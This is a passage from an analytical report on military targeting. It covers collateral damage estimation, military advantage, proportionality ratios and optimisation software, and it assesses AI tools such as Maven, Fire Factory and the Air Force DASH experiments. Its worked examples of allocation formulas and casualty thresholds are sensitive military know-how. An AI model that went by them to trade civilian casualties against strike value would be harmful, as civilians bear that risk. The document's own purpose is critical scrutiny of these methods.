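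The staff must still consider them. The targeting cycle includes a broader estimate of a strike's effects, in which someone should notice that the hospital will lose power. But that estimate has no standard worksheet of this kind, and a written description usually gets less attention in a briefing than a number.

The method also assumes that the weapon will work as designed and that the crew won't change its tactics. Its figures assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the hazard area can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. The method doesn't cover nuclear weapons or information operations, and analysts don't have to use it for tank guns, machine guns or many of the smaller guns and rockets on aircraft.

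Analysts must include every building in the estimate, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable. The examples of uninhabitable buildings given in 2015 include "dilapidated shacks" and buildings without roofs, but people do live in such places after months of bombing. The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to use current intelligence to decide whether to include a building, but an analyst looking at a picture of a ruin needs a reason to request that intelligence.

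Pictures also go out of date. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs ruled that analysts could not use images more than 90 days old, or 180 if there was no sign of change in the area. The 2015 edition instead requires analysts who have no image less than 90 days old to tell the commander about the additional risk. This is more practical when clouds or a shortage of aircraft prevent new pictures, but it also lets analysts work from very old ones, even though a camp for displaced families can appear in an afternoon.

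### How accurate are the estimates?

The method contains errors in both directions. Analysts round figures up, use maximum densities for special events and treat unidentified people in dual-use buildings as civilians, which tends to make the estimate too high. The method also leaves out passers-by, malfunctions and secondary explosions, which makes the estimate too low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result conservative, meaning that it should err on the side of caution. It may do so on average, but establishing this requires comparing estimates with what investigators found after real strikes.

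Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian harm at the US research organisation CNA, has argued for statistics on how well the estimation tools work. In an email to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, he rejected the idea that developing them was impractical and said they were needed because of the differences "we observe between predicted and actual collateral damage outcomes". According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon's position was that the process is rigorous, that the Pentagon routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis, and that it does not need such statistics.

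Lewis has the better argument. Tests on a range can measure how far fragments fly, but not how many people sleep in a particular apartment block or how often the staff identifies the wrong building. Analysts may well follow the procedure rigorously, as the Pentagon says, but it can still give the wrong answer if one of its inputs is wrong, and the population tables are an obvious candidate.

His observation that predictions and outcomes differ is weaker evidence than a study would be, because it doesn't establish how often they differ, by how much or in which direction. The note that most incidents come from misidentification suggests that the largest source of error lies outside the worksheet, but without a count of incidents nobody can tell how much larger it is than the others.

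One proposal is to recalibrate the method by correcting its systematic errors. An advocate quoted by Defense Daily said that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom of action, while correcting underestimates would fix an error that endangers civilians. The proposal should therefore appeal to both soldiers and humanitarian organisations. However, lower estimates could allow strikes that commanders would previously have rejected, so a more accurate method could lead to more deaths in total.

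To test these estimates, a study would need the estimate for the option that the unit carried out, and investigators who didn't know that estimate when they counted the casualties. They would need to visit the site, because overhead cameras can't show who is under the rubble. The study should also separate strikes on misidentified targets from strikes on correctly identified ones, since the remedies are different. Even then, it would mostly cover strikes with low estimates, because commanders reject many options with high ones.

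Averages could also hide large errors in individual estimates. Suppose the method estimates one casualty for each of 100 strikes, and investigators find exactly 100 casualties, 90 of them from three strikes. The estimates are correct on average but would have been of little help to the commanders who ordered those three strikes. Multiplying every estimate by the same correction would not fix this. The study would have to find out what the three strikes had in common, perhaps fuel stores or crowded basements, and add that to the method.

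### What software already does

Analysts had software for this work long before the current generation of AI. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs to estimate collateral damage. They also designed the method to work without automated tools. The calculation is multiplication and addition, and drawing a hazard area on a picture requires no machine learning.

It is unclear which program analysts use now. Defense Daily described DCiDE as the former tool and the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine as the current one, but the Joint Targeting School still lists DCiDE among its course materials for 2026. The school may be slower to change than units in the field.

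The school teaches the method by hand first. Students get a one-hour introduction to an automated program after both exams, and nobody tests them on it. In the practical exam they have 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet, or 105 with a calculator. The small difference suggests that arithmetic takes up little of the time. An analyst who has worked through dozens of estimates with a calculator is more likely to notice when a program produces a strange one. The week of manual training therefore seems a sensible protection against automation bias, and worth keeping even if software makes the estimates faster.

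### What AI could add

CNA has proposed using AI to alert analysts when civilians newly arrive near a target and when something else has changed since the estimate was made. These alerts address weaknesses that the Joint Chiefs acknowledge. The method for estimating collateral damage excludes people passing through, and the Joint Chiefs call the estimates "perishable".

The analyst might finish the noon estimate for the depot on Tuesday, two days before the strike. If 30 people then gather outside the bus company's shed on Thursday morning to buy tickets, an image classifier analysing the video could detect them and alert the crew. A program that compared Thursday's picture with Tuesday's might find a new tent behind the apartments and send the estimate back to the analyst. In both cases, the software only has to prompt a person to look again, not predict casualties or judge whether they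 would be excessive.

Such alerts would often be wrong, even if the classifier were good. Suppose new civilians arrive before 50 out of 1,000 strikes. The classifier detects 90 per cent of these arrivals and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. The crews would receive 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds would be false. This might be acceptable if checking each alert takes a minute, but it becomes a problem when crews grow used to false alarms and stop checking.

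The system would also fail to give an alert before five strikes where civilians had arrived. It would be right to give none before the other 855 strikes without an alert, so crews would learn to trust the absence of one. But a camera can't see through a roof, and a classifier trained on crowds in daylight may miss a family at night. The alert should add to the existing checks. If staff used it as a reason to watch the target for less time, civilians could be in more danger than before.

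Neither alert addresses misidentification directly. If the staff mistakes a bus garage for an army depot, a program that detects change won't reveal the mistake, because the garage will look the same as before. AI might also help with identification, but that is harder than detecting that people have arrived, and a classifier that is confidently wrong could make the error worse.

Some researchers want software to model the harm itself. In 2025, Clara Maathuis and Kasper Cools published a collateral damage model for an unusual target, an enemy's AI system. The model represents the target, the means of attack and the surroundings in a structured form, and is used to assess how far unintended effects could spread, how severe they could be and how likely they are. It is useful to follow effects through connected systems, which a worksheet built around floor area can't do. If the depot's computers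 shared a server with the town's hospital, for example, this kind of model could at least represent the connection.

Maathuis and Cools evaluated their model by applying it to an example. This shows that someone can fill in its categories and follow its reasoning from start to finish. It doesn't show that the model's estimates are accurate, which would require comparing them with real outcomes, or that they are better than a trained analyst's. It also doesn't show that the model would work for an ordinary strike on a building in a town.

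The same difficulty would arise sooner with a program that learned to predict casualties from past strikes, because it would need thousands of records that link an estimate, a weapon and a place to a reliable count of the people harmed. Lewis wants the same records for checking the existing method. If armed forces don't collect them, developers will have to train their programs on the old estimates, and the programs will repeat the mistakes in those estimates more quickly.

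### The offices that would collect the evidence

For a few years the Pentagon was building an organisation that might have kept such records. Two reviews begun in 2021 examined the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa and a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of civilians. According to Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023), the reviews led to a 52-page instruction in December 2023 on how the whole department, from its leadership down to the regional commands, should prevent and respond to civilian harm.

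The department also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support this work. In March 2025, US newspapers reported that the new administration planned to close it. Closing it outright is complicated because federal law provides for the center and requires the department to report to Congress on its activities. *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* is one of these reports. It was issued under the name "Department of War", which the Pentagon adopted in September 2025, so the department was apparently still reporting to Congress after the planned closure became public.

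That is weak evidence that the center still functions. The report covers October 2023 to September 2024, before the change of administration, so it can't show how many staff remained in 2025 or 2026. A department can also meet a reporting requirement while giving an office very little to do.

The estimation method doesn't depend on the center, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue the instruction and the Joint Targeting School still trains analysts. In November 2025 the school's course received a new three-year certification as credit towards an officer's joint qualification. The future of the center, which could help the United States learn from the results of these estimates, is much less certain.

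## Can software estimate military advantage?

Analysts have a worksheet for the harm side of the proportionality comparison, but the law has no formula for the other side, the "concrete and direct military advantage". A software developer might still offer a number for it, because people use "advantage" to mean three different things, and one of them is fairly easy to calculate.

### Damage, effect and advantage

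The *probability of damage* is the chance that a strike will do the planned physical damage to the target. Software can estimate it from weapon tests and records of earlier strikes. Staffs made such estimates long before AI. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, cites a figure from the Second World War, when it took 108 bombers and 648 bombs to have a 96 per cent chance of just two hits on a German power plant.

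The *military effect* of a strike is what the damage does to the enemy's ability to fight. A strike can do the intended damage and still have little military effect. In 1998, US cruise missiles hit a site at Khost in Afghanistan, where intelligence officers believed al-Qaeda's leaders were meeting. As Chapa recounts, the missiles struck their intended target, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar. Even a perfect estimate of the damage would not have shown that he was elsewhere.

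*Military advantage*, in the legal sense, is what the effect is worth to the attacker's operation, so it depends on what the commander is trying to do. Suppose a strike on the depot would leave the enemy short of 56 trucks over the next two weeks. A commander who expects to fight in the area for a month would gain a lot, but one who plans to leave in three days would gain almost nothing, even though the damage and the effect on the enemy are the same. A program can't detect this difference from pictures of the depot, because the difference depends on the commander's plan.

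The commander could enter the plan into the program and give each of its aims a weight. The program could then work out which options serve those aims best. But the weights would be the commander's own judgement, and the result would be no sounder than that judgement.

### How doctrine connects a strike to its purpose

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want targeting to form a "logical chain of causes and effects" from each engagement to the strategic objectives. A unit carries out a *task* to create an *effect*, which is a change in the physical state or behaviour of the target or the larger system it belongs to. The effect should help achieve an *objective*. For the depot, the task might be to destroy the repair bays, the effect would be fewer trucks at the front, and the objective would be to stop the enemy from supplying a division that holds a river crossing. Each link is a prediction that could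 be wrong.

Doctrine lists several factors that help analysts estimate the effect. *Capacity* is the target's current and maximum output. *Recuperation* is the time and cost of getting it working again. *Depth* is the delay between disrupting the target and a measurable drop in the whole system's output.

Suppose the depot repairs 10 trucks a day and the strike would close it for 14 days. If nothing replaces the lost work, the enemy goes without 140 repaired trucks. If a second workshop can take over 6 repairs a day, the shortfall is (10 − 6) × 14 = 56 trucks. If repaired trucks also wait five days before they return to their units, the shortage will take that long to reach the front.

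A program can do this arithmetic instantly, and a larger model could follow thousands of trucks along every road in the region. Estimating the 6 is harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a target's functional characteristics, which include whether another site could do its work, are often difficult to discern. Two competent analysts could therefore build models that give very different answers. Better data on weapon damage would not show which was right, because it can't reveal the spare capacity of a workshop that the enemy has hidden.

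It is also harder to learn from a strike's effects than from the damage it causes. A drone can photograph a destroyed roof the same afternoon, but establishing whether the strike had the desired effect may take months. By then, other strikes and the enemy's own decisions have also changed the supply of trucks.

Even when staffs observe a change, they can interpret it in different ways. In September 2003 a US-led task force attacked fighters in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan and assessed that it had killed eight. Intelligence later indicated that fighters in the area had orders to split into teams of two to five. The account printed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff treats this as a sign that the attack had worked. That may well be right, since small teams can't easily mount large attacks. But small teams are also harder to find, so another analyst could record the same change as the enemy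 adapting successfully. A program trained on such records would learn whichever interpretation the staff had written down.

### When a priority score stands in for advantage

US doctrine distinguishes between a *high-value target*, which the enemy commander needs for the mission, and a *high-payoff target*, whose loss would significantly help the attacker's plan. A depot that supplies a division the attacker intends to bypass may be high-value without being high-payoff.

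Staffs rank the targets for a given period by priority. If there are too many, they draw a *cut line* where they expect resources to run out. Suppose a developer turns this ranking into a score out of 100. An optimiser that allocates aircraft needs a number to maximise, and the priority score is the obvious choice. This is reasonable if the score only decides which targets get aircraft. It becomes dangerous if someone also compares the score with expected casualties, because the score doesn't measure what each strike is worth.

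A priority order ranks one target above another but doesn't show how much more valuable it is. If the developer gives a depot 100 points and three minor targets 40 each, an optimiser that adds up points will select the three minor targets, even if their loss would hardly affect the enemy. The cut line doesn't measure value either, because extra aircraft would move it down the list without making any target more valuable.

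Scores for individual targets also miss how targets depend on one another. If the depot and the second workshop can each do the other's work, closing one gains little unless the other is closed too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list may make the entire list ineffective. An accurate score for the depot would therefore have to change whenever the staff added the workshop to the list or took it off.

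### The case for putting numbers on it

Judging advantage without numbers has its own faults. Two commanders might value the same depot differently because one of them recently lost soldiers to an attack supplied from it. A model gives the same answer for the same inputs. It can also make assumptions explicit. An officer who doubts the estimate of 56 trucks can ask where the 6 came from, but would struggle to challenge a briefing that just describes the depot as "important". But consistency is only useful if the model is roughly right. If the model leaves out the second workshop, every staff that uses it will overestimate the effect in the same way.

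Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force and writes in a personal capacity, gives a moral argument for better predictions. He imagines a commander who believes that course of action A would kill 10 civilians and course B would kill 100. The objective would justify 10 deaths but not 100, so the commander chooses A. For reasons nobody could have known from the evidence, A kills 100, and B would have killed 10.

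In terms Chapa borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, A was permissible in the *evidence-relative* sense but impermissible in the *fact-relative* sense. The commander could do little about this at the moment of decision, but the armed forces could have improved the evidence beforehand. Better evidence makes the two kinds of judgement agree more often, and so should reduce the harm done by commanders who are trying to obey the rule. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a duty, whenever they can, to improve predictions of both the good and the harm an attack will do.

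Chapa doesn't argue for letting software decide what is proportionate. He thinks *deep learning*, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, can add to a commander's uncertainty because even its developers can't predict exactly what it will produce. He wants systems whose reasoning users can follow, and commanders who know enough about AI to recognise when an output is likely to be wrong. He thinks practice with the tool is not enough, because people can become good at using a program without understanding how it fails.

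Chapa's argument is convincing for damage and civilian harm, where staff can compare predictions with results, at least in principle. It is harder to apply to military advantage, as one of his examples shows. He is confident that killing bin Laden in 1998 would have changed the course of the conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda, but he is not confident that it would have dissuaded al-Qaeda from attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001. If this is still unclear after more than twenty years, a program could hardly have given a reliable figure for the military advantage in 1998.

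### The case against a computed ratio

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, accepts that AI decision support can sometimes help protect civilians. But in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), she objects to treating proportionality as a calculation. She argues that nobody can settle it in advance with fixed arithmetic values, because it requires moral, legal and strategic judgement about a particular situation. If a program presents its output as the statistically best solution, the commander may also take the number as a justification and see less reason to question it. In a longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025), she warns that relying too much on such models could make civilian harm seem normal.

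The depot example shows the problem with using a ratio. The table uses the earlier casualty estimates for the apartments and leaves out people in the depot. The large weapon would close the depot for 14 days, and the smaller one would close it for 7.

| Option | Truck shortfall | Expected civilian casualties | Trucks per casualty | Trucks per casualty without a second workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
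| Large weapon, midnight | 56 | 12 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| Large weapon, noon | 56 | 4 | 14 | 35 |
| Smaller weapon, noon | 28 | 1 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose someone decides that a strike must deprive the enemy of at least 20 trucks per civilian casualty. Using the large weapon at noon scores 14 if the model includes the second workshop, which fails the test, and 35 if it doesn't, which passes easily. The decision therefore depends on a guess about a building that nobody has seen, but the commander sees only the score. The threshold of 20 is also arbitrary, because trucks and casualties have no common unit and the law doesn't say how to convert one into the other. The ratio also ignores scale. A strike that deprived the enemy of 560 trucks and caused 40 civilian casualties would score 14, the same as one that deprived it of 56 trucks and caused 4 casualties.

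The numbers are still useful without a common unit. The midnight strike has the same effect as the noon strike with the large weapon but causes three times the casualties, so the staff can reject it without deciding how many trucks a life is worth. Software could find such cases quickly among hundreds of options. It can't choose between the two noon strikes this way, because one has more effect and the other does less harm. Nor can it establish that either is acceptable.

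People also make some of these comparisons from a rough idea of both sides, without calculating a ratio. According to Chapa, President Clinton removed a tannery owned by bin Laden from the 1998 target list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden significant harm.

One possible common unit is harm. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Chapa quotes, thinks attackers must predict both the harm their attack will cause and the harm it will prevent in current or future operations. If stopping the trucks would prevent a bombardment expected to kill 30 people, a staff could compare those 30 with the casualties across the road. This comparison is closer to what the rule is about than trucks per casualty. But investigators can count only the people a strike killed, not those who would have died without it. The staff would also have to make a moral judgement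 about whether saving its own soldiers weighs the same as harming the enemy's civilians.

The comparison would also have to apply the same standard to military benefits and civilian harm. If the staff counts deaths the strike might prevent next month, it should also count deaths the strike might cause next month, for example among patients who lose their electricity. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) points out that the law requires attackers to take indirect and delayed effects on civilians into account. A model that counted a long chain of military benefits but only immediate civilian casualties would be biased towards striking.

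Gunneflo and Noll (2023), however, observe in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that AI decision support and proportionality thinking both build on cost-benefit analysis. This helps explain why a program that scores strikes might seem natural to military lawyers as well as engineers.

According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the legal researcher Taylor Woodcock concluded that AI decision support systems currently lack the capacity for the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. This objection may weaken as programs improve. Estimates of military advantage will still depend on the commander's purpose, because even a much better program would need someone to decide what the operation was for.

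Dorsey is therefore right about the ratio, but her objection leaves Chapa's duty to improve predictions largely intact. Her argument alone can't establish whether commanders actually defer to computed figures, which is a separate, empirical question.

### A simulated team

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated a human operator and an AI system assessing proportionality together. No real staff took part. In their fictional scenario, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital monitoring links and disrupt the control of shipping. The team had an hour to plan.

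The simulation uses *system dynamics*, a method in which equations update several quantities over time as they affect one another. Maathuis and Cools assigned these starting values:

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Operator's expertise | 0.50 |
| AI's competence | 0.40 |
| Shared understanding of the situation | 0.25 |
| Operator's trust in the AI | 0.40 |
| Authority delegated to the AI | 0.20 |
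| Operator's mental workload | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty of the surroundings | 0.35 |

They also assigned the weights in the equation that raises or lowers the AI's authority:

**Rate of change in authority = (0.45 × trust) + (0.35 × shared understanding) − (0.25 × uncertainty)**

At the start this gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority rises. During the first half hour, the operator and the AI learn from each other, trust improves, and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses and the AI abruptly loses authority. The calculated military advantage falls below zero while the expected harm remains high. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team would have to delay, replan or abandon the strike.

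The advantage falls partly because the model ties it to the AI's authority. In a real operation, an hour without enemy air defences would be worth the same to the pilots whether or not the planners trusted their software. The score therefore combines the merits of the strike with the state of the team planning it. Maathuis and Cools print no formula for the advantage, the harm or the score, so readers can't separate the two. One reason they consider the model effective is that the AI loses authority under uncertainty, as doctrine would lead them to expect, but they wrote that behaviour into the equation themselves.

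Maathuis and Cools assumed the simulation's values, including the trust level of 0.40 and the speed at which trust fell, so the results are not evidence about real staffs. They do suggest that a team's assessment might become unstable when its trust in the software changes quickly, which an experiment with officers could test. But the paper reports results for only one set of values, so it is unclear whether a slightly higher starting trust would have greatly changed how much of the hour the score was positive.

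## How are weapons and delivery options matched to a target, and how well does software do it?

Estimating harm or advantage requires a specific option, and finding one involves two problems. The first, weaponeering, is working out how to achieve an effect on a single target, such as closing the depot for two weeks. The second, allocation, is dividing the limited aircraft, crews and munitions among all the targets on the list.

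Planners usually work on both problems together, but the two need different information and are difficult for different reasons.

| | Weaponeering | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would create the desired effect on this target? | Which forces should go to which targets, and when? |
| Main inputs | The desired effect, the target's weak points, the available weapons and aircraft, guidance on collateral damage | The solutions for every target, their priorities, and the available aircraft, crews, munitions and fuel |
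| Output | One or more options, each with a type and quantity of means | A schedule that assigns forces and supporting aircraft to targets |
| Main difficulty | Uncertainty about the target and the effect | The number of possible combinations |

### One target at a time

Computers have long helped with the calculations in weaponeering. The rest of the work is harder to automate. For example, a weaponeer may have to decide whether closing the repair bays for ten days is close enough to the two weeks the commander asked for, or guess what is behind a wall without any images of the other side.

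Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt AI weaponeering because they think the work needs experienced people. They don't test this judgement, but it is plausible, partly because weaponeers get so little feedback. A parcel company learns within a day or two whether each parcel arrived, so it can correct its software using millions of examples. An air force strikes far fewer targets, no two of them quite alike, and afterwards it can often see only the roof of a building it hit. Simulation could make up for some of the missing experience, but its accuracy is limited by how well someone has described the target.

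They do see a more modest use for AI in gathering information. Weaponeers now spend a lot of time contacting individual units to ask which weapons are in stock, which aircraft can carry them and which crews are free. A program that kept these facts in one place would save that time and leave the judgement to the weaponeer.

### Many targets at once

Mathematically, allocation is a *general assignment problem*. A program chooses at most one option for each target so that the whole plan achieves as much as possible with the available resources.

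Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan uses option j on target i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let vᵢ be the value of the target and pᵢⱼ the chance that the option creates the desired effect. The program looks for the plan with the highest total:

**Total value = sum over all i and j of (vᵢ × pᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ)**

Each target may receive at most one option. The plan also can't use more of any resource r, such as tanker fuel, than the force has. If aᵢⱼᵣ is the amount an option uses and bᵣ the amount available, then:

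**Sum over all i and j of (aᵢⱼᵣ × xᵢⱼ) ≤ bᵣ, for every resource r**

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of aircraft and targets. Ten aircraft can go to ten targets, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Fast methods always find the best plan in this simple case. Fuel, crew hours and timing make the problem much harder, so software for real schedules often produces a good plan that may not be the best.

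The best plan overall can be a bad one for the people near a particular target. Suppose a force can use means A and means B once each today. It wants to strike the depot and a second target, Q, in open country. Each target is worth one point.

| Option | Chance of the desired effect | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A on the depot | 0.8 | 1 |
| B on the depot | 0.7 | 4 |
| A on Q | 0.9 | 0 |
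| B on Q | 0.3 | 0 |

For the depot alone, the staff would choose A, which is more likely to work and endangers fewer people. But assigning A to the depot and B to Q gives the plan a total of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, while assigning B to the depot and A to Q gives 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. The program therefore assigns B to the depot.

The software has worked as designed. Q needs A more than the depot does, and the formula gives no weight to civilian casualties. But an officer who reads the finished plan sees only B listed for the depot, and could easily assume that the weaponeer recommended it.

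The developer could subtract a penalty for each expected casualty. At 0.1 points per casualty, the plan that sends B to the depot still scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0, but at 0.2 points it scores lower, 0.8 to 0.9. The ranking changes at one-sixth of a point, which is one-sixth of the value of a military target. There is no sound way to decide whether a casualty should count for more or less than that. Trucks per casualty had the same problem, but here the exchange rate is inside a formula that the commander may never see.

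A casualty limit doesn't solve this problem. If the commander rejects any option with more than 5 expected casualties, both depot options pass, and the program still ranks B higher.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If the force can use A again tomorrow, it could strike Q today and the depot tomorrow, both with A, for a total of 1.7 and one expected casualty. That is better than both of today's plans, provided the delay has no drawbacks, but a program that plans one day at a time would never find it.

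A better program would show its best plan beside one that assigns the less harmful option to the depot, and state the difference. Here, the best plan gains half a point of military value and adds three expected casualties. The commander could then decide whether the gain justifies the added casualties, wait a day, or ask for a second A.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are most enthusiastic about late changes to the plan, because software could work through the consequences in minutes. But every changed pairing is a new option with its own expected harm. If a new plan changes 40 pairings and an analyst needs 15 minutes to estimate the harm from each, the estimates will take ten hours of work. The staff could prepare estimates for the likely alternatives in advance, but much of that work would go unused. Otherwise they will be under pressure to keep the old estimates for the new plan.

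### Data about one's own forces

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that the system they propose, which doesn't exist yet, won't need a new kind of software for allocation. Adapting delivery companies' scheduling methods to it would take considerable work, but they don't consider the software the main obstacle.

The US military lacks up-to-date data about itself. An allocation program would need data on the condition of each aircraft and what it can carry, the availability and qualifications of each crew member, the location of each type of munition, and the supply of fuel and tankers. All of this information exists, but much of it is in individual squadrons' spreadsheets or slides, where people treat it as local paperwork.

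In one example, a target requires four weapons of a type that only specially qualified crews may use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft that can carry two of the weapons each, and two pilots are free. This appears to meet the requirement, but unless the database includes the pilots' qualifications, someone has to phone the squadron to find out whether they can fly the mission.

If a program treats a missing qualification as a "no", it discards an option that might have been the least harmful. If it treats the gap as a "yes", it may plan a mission that nobody can fly. Out-of-date entries are worse in one respect, because the program can't detect them as gaps. Suppose the database lists means A as ready when it is under repair. The staff discovers this on the morning of the strike, with B as the only alternative and little time to consider the effect on the apartments.

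Units are understandably reluctant to share their data because they worry that outsiders will misread it, find mistakes in it or overlook its limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to open its data for use by AI. This may help, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a Pentagon review made a similar commitment twenty years ago. Since then the department has become much better at sharing intelligence and the location of its own units, but it has made relatively little progress with information about munitions, crews and repairs, which an allocation program needs most.

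### Systems in use

Most public descriptions of real systems come from the companies that sell them and the armed forces that use them. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that security restrictions limit the technical detail and evaluations that outsiders can read.

Palantir, which develops Maven Smart System, says its product includes a tasking recommender that proposes which aircraft and munitions could go to which targets. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* (2026) quotes former Pentagon officials who say AI can help determine which weapons would be most effective, and a security analyst who says algorithms assign strike assets almost instantly. They were describing likely uses, since the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the tools.

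The best-known evidence for Maven is about how far it reduces the number of people needed for targeting. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say "did not go especially well". By 2022, 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That figure comes from a joint analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the research centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, which makes it more credible than a sales claim. But it measures labour, not how well weapons were matched to targets, and 20 people could in principle match them worse than 2,000 did. It also concerns the army's artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider air tasking significantly more complex.

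Israel's Fire Factory seems closer to a pure allocation program. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the program uses data on approved targets to calculate munition loads, assign targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. Israeli officials said people checked and approved the plans. These descriptions don't establish how good the plans are or how much weight, if any, the program gives to civilian harm.

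In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI *agents*, programs that can carry out several steps of a task without a new instruction for each. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The first uses of the Pentagon's agent network will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents. The announcement describes what the department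 intends the network to do. An "option" from the network might be a weapon paired with a target or just a suggestion to send a drone for a closer look, and how quickly it appears does not indicate its quality.

### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published test results from a series of experiments called the *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming*, or DASH. In each one, software developers spend about two weeks building tools for a small part of the work of *battle managers*, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The first took place in April 2025. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. This is a sensible design, although they may do better the second time because they have had practice.

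The second experiment, in July 2025, is the most relevant to weapon matching because it tested "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes how seven teams of developers, six from industry and one from the Air Force, watched battle managers work without AI, built tools to help them, and then compared human-only teams with teams that used the tools.

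Two officials from the Air Force group that led the experiments have given different figures for the results. Colonel John Ohlund, its director, gave one set to DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative to the group, gave another to The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

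| Measure | Ohlund | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16 times faster | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Number of options | 30 times as many | 10, against 3 from people |
| Quality | Error rates similar to people's | Options not always completely viable |

Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, and ten options are only about three times as many as three. The two officers may have been talking about different tools, or one may have included the time people spent reviewing the output. The software was much faster either way, but the figures "16 times" and "30 times" are unreliable.

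Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. If that rate applied to all 300, about 90 would be invalid, and a person who took ten seconds to check each option would need 50 minutes for one problem. Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the rate above 90 per cent, but this was a prediction, as the team hadn't yet fixed the program. Even at 90 per cent, about 30 options per problem would be invalid.

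The software ranked its 300 options, and a busy battle manager would probably look at only the first few. The validity of those few and the basis of the ranking therefore matter far more than the average validity of all 300. Ohlund said that the machines could rank options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. If expected civilian harm is not a factor in the ranking, the least harmful option could be too far down the list for the battle manager to see it.

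In one bad option Claude described, the software matched a weapon that relied on an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not work. An experienced planner would notice the problem immediately, but the option would look reasonable to someone who didn't know about the clouds. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account, though he thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

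The larger number of options did have benefits. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A program that doesn't default to one aircraft can suggest options from other services that an air force specialist would overlook. One of those options could also protect civilians best.

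### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The third experiment, in September 2025, has the most striking results. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise *courses of action*, which are sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent. Some problems involved planning an airstrike, while others had little to do with targeting, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. These are the figures from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*:

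| | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48 per cent | 97 per cent for the best tool |

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, which makes it look more impressive than it is. Suppose seven tools each have an 85 per cent chance of solving any given problem, and each attempts 20 problems. There is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one will solve 19 or more by luck. The Air Force would have to test the winner again on new problems to find out whether it was better than the others. The other tools' scores would also help.

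Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and limited them to an hour. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. For security reasons, they also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. The 48 per cent therefore measures how people perform under stress and outside their speciality, and a specialist team planning a routine strike would presumably do better.

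The comparison is still informative because wars do produce unfamiliar problems and tired staff. The people and the software tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. This gives software an advantage when the right answer depends on combining many facts from a long briefing.

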